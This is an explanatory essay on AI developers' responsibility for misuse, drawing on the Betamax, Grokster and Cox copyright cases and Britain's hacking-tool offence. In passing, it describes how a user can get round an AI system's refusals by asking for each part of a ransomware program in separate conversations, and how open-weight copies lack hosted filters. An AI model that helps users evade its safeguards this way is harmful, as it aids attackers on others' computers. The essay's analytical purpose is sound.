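# General-purpose AI and ordinary tools: does a wide range of abilities change who answers for harm?

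## What separates a general-purpose AI system from an ordinary tool

A general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can do many different kinds of task, most of which its maker did not choose in advance. The same system can write a letter, tutor a student in algebra and write a computer program. If its safeguards fail (the measures that make it refuse, block or report harmful requests), it can also write malicious code, which is software meant to damage, spy on, lock or break into computers without permission. These systems are therefore dual-use, meaning that they are useful for both lawful and harmful ends. Kitchen knives and telephones are dual-use too, and the law seldom makes their manufacturers pay for what customers do with them. Whether AI developers, the companies that train models and release them or sell access to them, deserve the same treatment depends partly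 on how closely their products resemble ordinary tools.

### The claim that AI is just a tool

Per Axbom, who writes on digital ethics, often hears that AI is just like an ordinary tool, as in the claim "It's really no different from a hammer" (*If a hammer was like AI*, 2023). When the chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people in January 2026, one defender likened criticism of it to blaming a pen, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026; CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

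A hammer does nothing until somebody picks it up. That person decides whether to build a shed or break a window with it, so they, and not the manufacturer, answer for the broken window. If AI is a tool in the same sense, the user alone answers for any misuse. Pasquale and Cockfield (2018), in *Beyond Instrumentalism*, call this view of technology instrumentalism and describe it as the dominant approach in the study of law and technology. Some software makers hold it too. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *When AI Moves Downstream*, discuss interviews with the developers of an open-source program for making deepfakes, realistic fake videos or images of real people. One argument in those interviews was that software is merely a tool and that the ethics of each use is up to the user.

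Taken literally, the argument would excuse every developer of every technology, as Grodzinsky and colleagues observe. They imagine a programmer who writes software designed to take over heart pacemakers without authorisation, and a second person who builds it into a program that kills people. They judge the first programmer directly morally culpable. Even a hammer maker has duties, since a firm whose hammer heads come off their handles can expect to pay for the injuries. Axbom accepts that AI is a tool but objects to the word "just", which he thinks "is there to shed accountability" by suggesting that all tools are ethically alike.

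### How a foundation model comes to write code

A general-purpose AI system contains a foundation model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers usually built older AI systems for a specific task. To predict which borrowers would default, for example, they collected records of past loans with known outcomes and trained a system until its predictions matched those outcomes. The resulting system could only predict loan defaults.

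The developer of a foundation model starts without a specific task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe the usual method, self-supervision, in which the developer hides words in an enormous body of text and trains the model to fill them in. The hidden words serve as the answers, so nobody has to label the text by hand. In chatbots, the hidden word is normally the next one. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the preceding text, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually followed.

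Although the training exercise is narrow, the text includes contracts, chemistry textbooks, Portuguese newspapers and computer programs, and a single set of parameters has to capture all their different patterns. Wang and colleagues explain that the model develops an internal representation of words, which it uses for tasks that nobody trained it to do. Developers then train it further, for example on good answers to instructions and on human ratings. This further training builds on the same representation, improving particular skills and teaching the model to refuse some requests.

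A general-purpose model learns to program in the same training that gives it its other abilities. The internet contains a vast amount of code, much of it with plain-English comments explaining what each part does, and a model trained on it learns how descriptions correspond to programs. When a user asks for a program that sorts holiday photographs by date, the system breaks the request into short pieces of text called tokens. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the system picks one and adds it to the text, repeating this until the program is complete. Many systems then run the program and use any error messages to fix it. A user who knows what the program should do does not need to know a programming language.

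### Backup software and ransomware

Now suppose the user asks for a program that encrypts the photographs. To encrypt a file is to scramble it with a secret key, so that only someone with the key can read it. Backup software routinely goes through the folders on a computer, encrypts each file and stores the result, so that a thief who steals the backup disk can't read anything on it. Ransomware, which criminals use for extortion, follows the same steps. The difference is that the owner of the files agreed to the backup and holds the key, while in a ransomware attack a stranger holds the key and offers to sell it. Deleting the readable originals isn't proof of an attack, because programs that encrypt a whole laptop for its owner's protection also leave no readable copy.

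Both programs perform the same function, so the harm comes from the context. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019), in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, point out that painting a "Welcome Home" sign takes the same basic brush operations as painting a racist threat. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, apply this point to the output of AI models. They imagine a user who has most of what is needed to make a toxic molecule but lacks the details of one chemical reaction. Those details are innocuous on their own, and nothing inside the model can control what the user does with them.

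The comparison between the two programs has a limit. A complete ransomware program usually displays a ransom demand, and it may also find and destroy backups or spread to other machines. A request for all of these features at once reveals the purpose, and an AI system can refuse it, but a user can hide that purpose by asking for each part in a separate conversation. A developer who blocked every request for file encryption would stop that user, but would also stop everyone who wanted to encrypt a backup.

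### Why breadth is not the whole difference

Breadth, the range of different tasks a system can do competently, is the obvious difference between a chatbot and a hammer, but personal computers have it too. The European Union's AI Act uses much the same idea when it defines a general-purpose model by its capacity for "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Bogen and colleagues note that the same PC can be used to commit fraud or to write the next great Broadway musical. Since the PC is an ordinary tool, breadth alone cannot explain why AI should be a special case.

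Breadth is also hard to measure. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) argues that the number of uses depends on how finely one describes a use. On a generous count, a basic algorithm such as symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data, is more general-purpose than a complete social-media system. Counting tasks instead of uses solves part of the problem, because encryption performs only one task, however many purposes it serves. But this count still does not distinguish a chatbot from a computer, since both perform many tasks.

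A general-purpose AI system leaves less work to the user than an ordinary tool does. A computer can do almost anything once someone has written the program. A search engine can find pages on almost any subject, but only if someone has already written them, and the reader then has to judge and adapt what they say. A chatbot writes new text or code to fit the request and will explain or correct it when the user comes back with a problem.

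This difference in effort was at issue after a man who had used ChatGPT in his planning blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. In *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, a column for Fortune, Lazzaro (2025) pointed out that the information came from the internet and was available by other means. The chatbot made it easier to get. Lazzaro made the same comparison for video: an AI tool can produce fake footage from a written sentence, while producing the same footage with traditional editing software takes skill, experience and an expensive package.

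Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI than with the other means available. Uplift varies from person to person. A short encryption script from a chatbot saves an experienced programmer a little time, but it gives someone who cannot program a new ability. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a search engine might have helped their hypothetical chemist nearly as much, but they do not resolve it.

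### Four questions for any tool or system

Four questions bring out these differences, and they apply to a statute, a crime or a product release as readily as to a hammer:

1. How wide is the range of uses?
2. Who makes the harmful thing, the user or the system?
3. Does the maker keep control after supply?
4. Can the harmful use be cut off without losing the good ones?

| | Range of uses | Who makes the harmful thing | Control after supply | Cutting off the harmful use |
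|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Narrow | The user | None | Impossible: a hammer that cannot break glass cannot drive nails |
| Personal computer | Very wide, given the programs | The user, or whoever wrote the program | Some, through updates | Unreliable |
| Search engine | Wide, though the task is always finding | Whoever wrote the page | Yes | Partial, by removing results |
| Chatbot on its developer's servers | Very wide | The system, at the user's request | Yes | Partial, with mistakes in both directions |
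| AI model with open weights | Very wide | The system, at the user's request | None over copies already made | Partial before release, and others may undo it |

The comparison between a chatbot and a pen is weak because a chatbot can supply the content. A person who writes a threatening letter with a pen intends the threat and chooses every word. If that person asks a chatbot for the letter instead, they still intend the threat, but the system writes the words. In most cases the request is still the main ground for blame, but the user's part no longer accounts for everything that went into the letter.

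Wang and colleagues argue that developers should not escape responsibility for later harms, partly because they "retain the ability to control the systems they release". That is true of a service that runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can watch for misuse, quickly change a filter or close an account. It is much less true when the developer releases a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, because anyone can then copy, run and alter the model. Bogen and colleagues add that an open-weight model cannot by itself provide the filters that surround a hosted chatbot. Whoever runs the copy has to install them.

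The fourth question is the hardest, and most of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* bears on it. Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the effect of chosen training data from a model, or for suppressing chosen content in its output. The paper warns policymakers not to expect these methods to yield a model that does "everything but X". Dangerous knowledge is often hard to separate from harmless knowledge. For example, a model can derive formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary high-school chemistry course, and deleting the course would remove far more than the formulas. A user can also type the deleted information into the conversation, and the model can then reason about it as before.

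The computer scientist Ed Felten called the underlying mistake the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Bogen and colleagues point out that a toaster cannot design a bioweapon, but it also cannot do much besides make toast. They do not conclude that partial measures are worthless, and they advise judges and regulators to decide what counts as a reasonable effort in each context and ask whether the developer made it.

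### Generality as a reason to excuse the developer

The hammer argument would work for a tool with only two uses. A different defence of AI developers starts from breadth itself. The policy writer Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), classes AI as a platform technology, one on which practically all other activity will come to rest. Somebody who defrauds thousands of people by telephone leaves them no claim against the phone company, and Ball traces that protection to the immense range of uses and misuses that a telephone network allows. Wang and colleagues supply a legal reason for such leniency: liability normally reaches only harms that a defendant could foresee, and the developer of a general-purpose system cannot foresee most of what people will do with it. (For related reasons they would have regulators aim at uses and not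 at models.)

The law professor Eugene Volokh argues on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that making a phone company answer for its callers would give it a power to police them that it ought not to have. He quotes an old ruling in which the court wrote, "Common carriers are not the censors of public or private morals." The court drew a comparison with a railway, which would have no right to refuse passengers just because its officers knew they were going to a bookmaker's gambling house.

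These arguments apply only partly to AI. The courts excused railways and phone companies because they were common carriers, with no right to turn customers away over what they might do. AI developers refuse requests every day. Some misuse is also foreseeable. A developer cannot know which customer will ask for ransomware, but it knows that some will, which is why it trains the model to refuse. A chatbot can also write a fraudster's script, whereas a telephone only carries it. Volokh's worry still applies, however, because a developer that must answer for its users has a strong motive to restrict what they may ask, and some of the people it turns away will have had good reasons for asking.

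Grimmelmann and Widder challenge the defence most directly in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, presented at a 2024 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. They find the appeal to generality intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why a technology's other uses should override the fact that some of its uses are harmful. They identify six factors that explain when the appeal is persuasive and use them to examine generative AI. Courts have faced a version of this puzzle for decades with products that have both lawful and unlawful uses.

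The excuse may appeal partly because of the name. "General-purpose technology" is an established term in economics. By one standard test, recounted in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023), such a technology must be a single recognisable thing, come into wide use across the economy, have many different uses and create many spillover effects. Electricity is the usual example. None of these criteria concerns blame, so meeting them all doesn't settle who is responsible when somebody misuses the technology.

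### Five features that shift responsibility

Wolf and colleagues had already treated generality as one consideration among several in deciding when moral responsibility should pass back from the person who misuses software to its developers. Their Fixed History model takes the software as given, like the paint in the threatening sign, and leaves its developers out of the analysis. In the Chained History model, responsibility can pass back to them. Five features of the software help determine which model fits.

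- Closeness to the hardware: the writers of a component deep in an operating system, such as the code that manages memory, bear little responsibility for what applications do with it.
- Risk: the more risk one can reasonably associate with the software, the more responsibility goes back. Wolf and colleagues compare the handling of nuclear material with the handling of lumber.
- Sensitivity of data: a calculator app sees only the numbers that people type in, while face-recognition software handles personal information.
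- Control over, or knowledge of, future users: a professor who shows a working attack program to a closed class of security students bears less responsibility for later misuse than one who posts it on an open website.
- General or special purpose: the code that operates a touch screen serves every application on a phone, so its presence reveals almost nothing about the dangers of any one of them. Face recognition brings privacy risks wherever it goes. General-purpose software therefore points towards less responsibility.

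No feature automatically outranks the others, and Wolf and colleagues do not offer them as a checklist. Grodzinsky and colleagues, the same three scholars, later applied the features to AI. In that analysis, closeness to the hardware was irrelevant. Generality counted in favour of excusing the developer, while risk, data and lack of control over users all counted against it.

Some of that scoring needs revision for today's chatbots. The paper rates AI as risky because it changes as it acquires new information, but a typical chatbot's parameters stay fixed while people use it. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a better reason when he told Lazzaro in January 2025 that developers cannot predict what their systems will produce and that the techniques for keeping them safe are "still much too limited and brittle". The paper also assumes that developers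 have very little control over who acquires an AI. That is true of open weights, but a company that runs its own service can check who its customers are and give some of them more access than others. By Grodzinsky and colleagues' reasoning, a developer who uses such controls is less responsible for what happens downstream, and making no attempt to limit the harm is an ethical failure in its own right.

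## Video recorders and internet providers: products with lawful and unlawful uses

American courts developed much of their law on multi-use products in copyright disputes. Anyone who copies a film or song without the copyright owner's permission or a legal excuse infringes the copyright. Contributory liability is legal responsibility for helping another person commit a wrong, in this case a customer's infringement. The Copyright Act does not expressly address contributory liability, so judges have had to decide how much help makes someone liable.

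The Supreme Court first held a company liable for copyright infringement by others in 1911. The Kalem Company had made an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben Hur* and sold it to dealers, who arranged for theatres to show it. The theatres gave the infringing performances, but Kalem had advertised the film for that use. Kalem had also supplied the story itself, whereas the sellers in the later cases supplied only equipment or a connection.

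### The Betamax recorder

Sony's Betamax was an early home video recorder that copied television programmes onto tape. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976, arguing that some owners were infringing copyright and that Sony had sold them the means to do it. The studios wanted damages and an end to sales of the machine, but sought nothing from its owners. Sony narrowly won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) recounts that the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, but Justice O'Connor changed her mind.

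Surveys by both sides showed that most owners used the Betamax for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme to watch once at a more convenient time and then erase. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, found this lawful for two reasons. First, many copyright owners did not mind. The major sports leagues and Fred Rogers, the presenter of a popular children's programme, testified that they had no objection. Second, even where the owner did object, private time-shifting was fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying, because the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them. The four dissenters disagreed because home viewers copied whole programmes and added nothing of their own.

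Some recordings were still unlawful, such as those made to sell. Stevens borrowed a rule for these from patent law. A patent holder can sue the seller of a part made specially to infringe the patent, but not the seller of a "staple article of commerce", an ordinary product with other substantial uses. Without that limit, the holder of a patent on one use of a common chemical could control its sale for every other use. Universal and Disney owned well under 10% of television programming, and a victory would have given them power over a machine that viewers also used to record the rest.

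The majority therefore held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Because the product only has to be "capable" of lawful uses, they do not have to be the most common ones. Stevens also noted that Sony's only contact with its customers came at the moment of sale. It could not know which of them would infringe or do anything about those who did.

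### Grokster and the rule on inducement

Twenty-one years later, two software companies, Grokster and StreamCast, tried to use the Betamax decision to defend themselves. They gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, without a central server. Film studios and record companies sued them in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a judgment that WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces in its legal database. A statistician working for the studios found that copyrighted works made up nearly 90% of the files on one of the networks. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software.

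The programs also had lawful uses, such as sharing Shakespeare's plays and music by performers who wanted an audience. An appeals court read the Betamax case to mean that the distributor of a product with substantial lawful uses was not liable unless it knew of specific infringements and failed to act. These companies could not see what their users copied, so the court ruled for them.

The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Souter explained that the Betamax rule stops a court from presuming bad intent merely because a company sells a product that some people will misuse, but does not require the court to ignore direct evidence of it. Under the rule lawyers call inducement, a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringements, however many lawful uses the product has.

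The Court had plenty of evidence against the two companies. Both had pursued former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that the courts had found likely to be unlawful, and StreamCast's chief technology officer had written that the aim was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued". Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, though the Court added that this failure would not have been enough by itself to make them liable. Both made their money from advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringement. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without finally deciding liability, because the appeal concerned only whether the companies could win without a trial.

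### Cox and the billion-dollar verdict

Neither decision settled what a company must do when it learns that a particular customer is breaking the law. For more than fifty years, most lower courts had held a company liable if it knew of an infringement and "materially contributed" to it, and in the internet age they applied this test to services that kept supplying known infringers. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026.

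Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired MarkMonitor to find people sharing their songs illegally. MarkMonitor could trace the sharing to an internet address, and so to a Cox account, but not to a person. In about two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox responded to repeated notices about an account with warnings and temporary suspensions, and after thirteen notices it would consider closing the account. It closed only 32 accounts for infringement in that period, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands of customers for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

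A jury found Cox liable for infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, a little under $100,000 for each. In 2024 an appeals court threw out the award and one of the two grounds for it, but upheld contributory liability. It reasoned that the law condemned supplying a product to someone the supplier knows will infringe. All nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse.

Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it *intended* customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this in two ways:

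- Inducement: the provider actively encouraged infringement, as Grokster and StreamCast appeared to have done.
- Tailoring: the provider sold a service with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had neither encouraged infringement nor designed its service for it. It had told customers not to infringe, and its service carried all kinds of ordinary internet traffic. Cox knew about the infringement and did too little to stop it, but that did not amount to intending it.

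Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed that there are only two routes to liability. She would have kept the older doctrine of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intention from knowledge. For example, a person who gives someone a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, may be liable even without wanting the shooting. Cox was not liable under her approach because it knew only which connection an infringer had used. The infringer might have been anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

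She objected that the majority's rule would protect even a provider who knew much more. If a man walked into the shop and explained that he needed a new connection because his last provider had cut him off for years of piracy, the provider could sign him up without risk. She also argued that the decision undermined the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which shields internet companies from some copyright claims if, among other things, they have a policy of terminating repeat infringers. A company that faces no liability does not need this protection. Thomas answered that the Act creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable.

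Several scholars have criticised the majority's reasoning. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) write in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that the majority misdescribes earlier cases and distorts the ordinary meaning of "intent", though they also warn critics against missing the larger point. Ochoa's criticism is the most useful for AI, because it is that the majority applied a rule made for products to a service without discussing the difference. Sony sold a machine and never dealt with the buyer again, whereas Cox had a continuing relationship with its customers and could stop serving them once it learned what they were doing.

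At least one trial judge has already let a copyright claim over ignored notices go ahead. A photographer alleged that Twitter had ignored all of the more than 100 notices he sent about his pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the judge allowed his claims because Cox, the internet provider in the earlier case, had at least tried to discourage infringement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, under which inaction is not enough for liability. The ruling is also preliminary, since at that stage a judge must assume that the allegations are true.

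### Why more lawful uses mean more protection

Sony won the Betamax case even though its recorder performed only one task, recording television. The law requires a substantial lawful use, which a product can have without being broad, though breadth makes the requirement very easy to meet. To prove that a product is tailored to infringement, a copyright owner has to rule out every substantial lawful use, while the seller needs to point to only one. The owner might succeed against a gadget that only removes the copy protection from rented films, but no owner could succeed against an internet connection that carries email, banking and school lessons.

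A wide range of uses also helps the seller against a claim of inducement, though less reliably. A company that advertises its product for everything leaves little evidence that it was promoting one unlawful use. But if there is such evidence, the other uses are no defence.

These cases partly answer Grimmelmann and Widder, who asked why a technology's good uses should excuse its harmful ones. Grokster explains that when a product is good for nothing but infringement, it is fair to presume that the seller wants infringement. Each lawful reason for buying the product makes that presumption less fair. Holding Sony liable would also have taken the Betamax away from viewers who taped football matches, as well as from pirates, and broadcasters who welcomed the extra audience would have lost it.

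Both reasons have limits. The first matters only where liability depends on the seller's intent, which much of the law does not require. The second is weaker when a company can stop the harmful use without affecting the others. The test also takes little account of how much harm a product does. In Grokster, the studios asked the Court to rule that 10% lawful use was not "substantial", but the Court declined to decide. A product with a hundred million users can therefore enable far more infringement than an obscure piracy tool and still be protected.

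The result may also depend on what a court treats as the product. The chipmaker Nvidia supplies a software toolkit for building language models. A group of authors alleged that the toolkit included small programs for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. Nvidia defended the toolkit as a general-purpose platform, like Cox's internet service. In May 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge considered the programs separately from the toolkit and allowed the claim to proceed because they plausibly had no lawful use.

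An AI developer that added a special feature for copying protected characters could face the same treatment. But most of a chatbot's harmful abilities, such as writing ransomware, are not separate features, so a court cannot judge each one on its own.

### When the system composes the output

AI companies quickly used the decision. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) advised that a developer should not be liable merely because some users generate infringing material, as long as the tool has substantial lawful uses and the developer does not steer people towards infringement. The National Law Review reported that, before Cox, a court had held that OpenAI could be liable for its users' infringements without actually knowing about them. After the decision, the New York Times and the Daily News dropped their claim that OpenAI had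 materially contributed to its users' infringement. The court dismissed the claim permanently, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

Some publishers hope that Cox will help them instead. Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* suggests that a model built to write like a human author might count as a service tailored to infringement, or as an inducement to it. This argument looks weak, because good prose infringes copyright only if it copies protected material, and much of the writing people ask chatbots for copies no one.

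The better argument against the AI companies does not depend on contributory liability. The four questions from the previous section show where an image generator differs from the products in the earlier cases.

| | Range of uses | Who makes the infringing copy | Control after supply | Cutting off the infringement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betamax recorder | Narrow, mostly lawful | The owner, from a broadcast | None | Impossible without stopping lawful recording |
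| Grokster's software | Any kind of file | Users, from other users' files | Little | Partial, through filters that neither company developed |
| Cox's internet service | Very wide | Subscribers, from other people's files | Yes, by suspending a connection | Only by cutting off everyone who shares the connection |
| Image generator on its developer's servers | Many kinds of picture | The system, at the user's request | Yes | Partial, by filtering requests and pictures |

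A video recorder copies a programme that somebody else has broadcast. Stevens relied on this when he distinguished Sony from Kalem, because Kalem had supplied the work itself, whereas Betamax owners taped the studios' own broadcasts. If somebody types the name of a cartoon character into an image generator and receives a detailed picture of it, the shapes and colours come from the system, which its developer trained on existing pictures. In that respect the developer resembles Kalem more than Sony, although Kalem's film had one obvious use and an image generator has many.

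If the developer made the copy, it is a direct infringer, and the two routes in Cox are irrelevant. Ochoa notes that direct liability does not require knowledge or intention, so not meaning to infringe is no defence. The system's other uses are no defence either, just as a newspaper that prints a stolen photograph cannot defend itself by pointing to the photographs it paid for.

The developer can answer that the user made the copy, just as a Betamax owner did by pressing the record button. That answer is more convincing when a user uploads a film still and asks for a brighter version, because the user has supplied the protected picture and the system is working much like a photocopier. It is less convincing when a user asks only for "a superhero" and gets a famous one, because that user has supplied almost nothing.

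Disney and Universal, the studios that sued Sony over the Betamax, are now suing Midjourney, which runs an image generator. Their complaint compares it to a vending machine for unauthorised copies. The comparison suits their case because the company that runs a vending machine also stocks it. Midjourney has relied on Cox to argue that a provider is not liable merely because some users exploit its service, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that Cox still allows claims against companies that promote infringement on purpose. Both arguments concern contributory liability, which leaves open whether Midjourney or its users made the pictures.

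Under a further doctrine, vicarious liability, a company is liable if it profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. The Supreme Court did not address this doctrine in Cox. The appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. An AI company that charges a flat subscription could make the same argument, but one that charges for each picture earns money from every infringing picture. An AI company can also inspect and block requests, which Cox could not do.

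These are all copyright rulings, and they do not settle who answers for an injury or a crime. Injury suits rest on other branches of law, and some criminal statutes ban supplying certain tools outright. Even trademark law, which is closely related to copyright, has a different test. Ochoa points out that a company can be liable under trademark law if it keeps supplying a customer who it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. That test is very close to the standard the Court rejected in Cox.

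### Landlords, phone companies and other suppliers

The argument behind the copyright cases applies more generally, because almost every wrong depends on ordinary supplies. A fraudster makes phone calls, rents a flat and pays for electricity, and the phone company, the landlord and the power company all know that some of their customers are criminals. If supplying something with that kind of knowledge were enough for liability, it would be difficult to say where liability stopped. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should’ve Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) makes this point about Cox, observing that the electric company also makes online infringement possible.

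The argument is partly about fairness, since the fraudster chose to commit the fraud and the landlord did not, and partly about Volokh's worry that suppliers would start to police their customers. An internet provider that had to pay for its customers' infringements would disconnect people based on accusations, without a trial. Because the notices identified connections, not people, a whole family or student residence could lose its service over one person's downloads. Ochoa would have preferred Sotomayor's approach but still considers loss of internet access a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement.

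The Supreme Court has accepted similar reasoning outside copyright, in cases that Justice Sotomayor discusses in her opinion. In 2023 it ruled that a terrorist group's ordinary use of social media platforms was not enough to make the companies liable for a terrorist attack. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim against American gun manufacturers. The justices accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling to criminals, but found that Mexico had not shown that the manufacturers took part in those sales or wanted them to succeed.

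The main reply is that the victim may have nobody else to sue. Direct wrongdoers can be anonymous, unable to pay or too numerous. The Court acknowledged in Grokster that a claim against the distributor may then be "the only practical alternative", and Thomas conceded in Cox that suing individual file-sharers "does little to stem the tide". In such cases, a rule that protects every supplier leaves the loss with the victim, even where the supplier could have prevented it cheaply.

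Courts already accept this reply in some cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that courts have held the owner of an entertainment venue vicariously liable for infringing performances there. A landlord who collects a fixed rent and stays away is in a different position, because the landlord neither supervises the tenant nor profits directly from the infringement.

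The reply is persuasive when a supplier knows which customer is doing wrong and can stop that customer without hurting others. It is much less persuasive when the supplier knows only that some customers must be doing wrong. Cox was somewhere in between. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is usually better placed than Cox was, because it can connect an account with the full text of each request and close that account without cutting off anyone else. But its staff will never read most conversations. A developer that releases open weights is in much the same position as Sony was after it sold a Betamax.

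## Britain's offence of supplying hacking tools

In Britain, a person who supplies a hacking tool can go to prison, whereas the American copyright cases decided who should pay compensation. Prosecutors do not always have to prove that the supplier wanted anyone to commit a crime. The offence, *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*, is in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Parliament approved it in 2006 in response to a growing market in malicious software and "hacker tools", according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Computer Misuse Act*.

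### Three ways to commit the offence

Section 3A builds on three other offences in the Act: gaining unauthorised access to a computer, impairing a computer without authority, and causing or risking serious damage by such means, for example to a power network. A person can break section 3A in three ways:

- Making or supplying with intent: the person makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply an "article", intending that somebody will use it to commit one of those offences or to help commit one.
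- Supplying with belief: the person supplies an article, or offers to, "believing that it is likely to be used" for one of those offences.
- Obtaining: the person acquires an article in order to use it for one of those offences, or so that somebody can supply it for that use.

An "article" includes any program or electronic data, so both a virus and a list of stolen passwords count. The maximum sentence is two years.

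Suppose a programmer writes software that guesses passwords. If she writes it so that a friend can break into an ex-partner's email, she commits the offence by writing it, even if the friend never runs it. If she writes it to test her own company's passwords and later puts it online with no criminal intent, her guilt depends on what she believed about the people who would download it. A man who downloads it to break into his neighbour's computer is guilty as soon as he has it.

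The belief rule covers supplying but not making. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) overstated the law by reporting that it also prohibited creating a tool that the developer merely believed likely to be misused. A researcher who writes dangerous code for study and keeps it private is safe if they have no criminal intent. Likewise, the belief rule applies to an AI developer who trains a model that can write malicious code only once the developer supplies something.

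### Why network scanners caused alarm

A network scanner such as Nmap sends short messages to a range of internet addresses. The replies show which computers are switched on, which of their services accept connections and often what software they run. A company's security staff can run a scan to find a forgotten server and update it, and an intruder can run the same scan to choose a server to attack.

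Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, wrote in *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper from the end of 2007, that almost every hacking tool is dual-use, "from perl to nmap". (Perl is a general-purpose programming language.) He asked whether an honest person who runs a download site commits an offence if many criminals download a tool from it. One reader, a software engineer, replied that criminals were certain to use Nmap, Perl or any new tool the engineer might write.

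The answer depends on the word "likely", which the Act does not define. While the bill was going through Parliament, the Home Office suggested that it meant a 50% chance, but the prosecutors' guidance omitted the figure. Instead, the Crown Prosecution Service advises prosecutors to look at what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Sending a tool to a "closed and vetted list" of security professionals, for example, looks better than posting it openly. The supplier must also have believed that criminal use was likely, and "mere suspicion is not enough". Prosecutors then consider five questions:

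1. Did somebody develop the article "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing a computer misuse offence?
2. Is it on sale widely, through legitimate commercial channels?
3. Do many people use it for legitimate purposes?
4. Does it have a large number of installations?
5. How did the context of the offence compare with the article's original intended purpose?

Clayton liked the start of the first question and thought words like "primarily" and "deliberately" would have made a sensible law. He objected to the second because it assumes that software is generally sold. Nmap and Perl are free, as is much other software defenders use every day. He also thought the fifth question missed the point of dual use, since an attacker may use a scanner for exactly what its author designed it to do.

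A program does not have to satisfy every question, and a free one can do well on the others. Clayton thought people should be able to distribute Perl without worry because it had millions of users. The developer of a new, free and specialised tool has the most to fear, because it has no sales and few users. One of Clayton's readers noticed this immediately, and critics quoted by Virus Bulletin also worried about new products.

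A general-purpose chatbot does well on nearly every question in the guidance. Its developer sells subscriptions openly, millions of people use it for homework and office work, and it was not built solely for hacking. The guidance therefore favours broad, popular products, even though a popular product may help more criminals in total than an obscure one.

This protection depends on prosecutors' judgment. The guidance governs whether to bring a charge, but as Clayton pointed out, a court deciding on guilt will apply the statute. When the Crown Prosecution Service revised its guidance in 2020, the CyberUp Campaign, which campaigns for reform of the Act, complained in *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020) that it still gave researchers no certainty.

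### The treaty test: what is the device primarily for?

The main international treaty on computer crime, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, uses a narrower test. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, drew it up in 2001. It has 76 parties, including the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols*. Article 6 requires them to criminalise making, selling or distributing certain devices, a term that includes computer programs.

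A program falls under Article 6 only if it is "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" a computer crime, such as illegal access or damage to data, and the supplier intends somebody to use it for such a crime. The British rule on making or supplying with intent requires only the intent, and the rule on belief requires neither. Britain can go further because the treaty sets a minimum.

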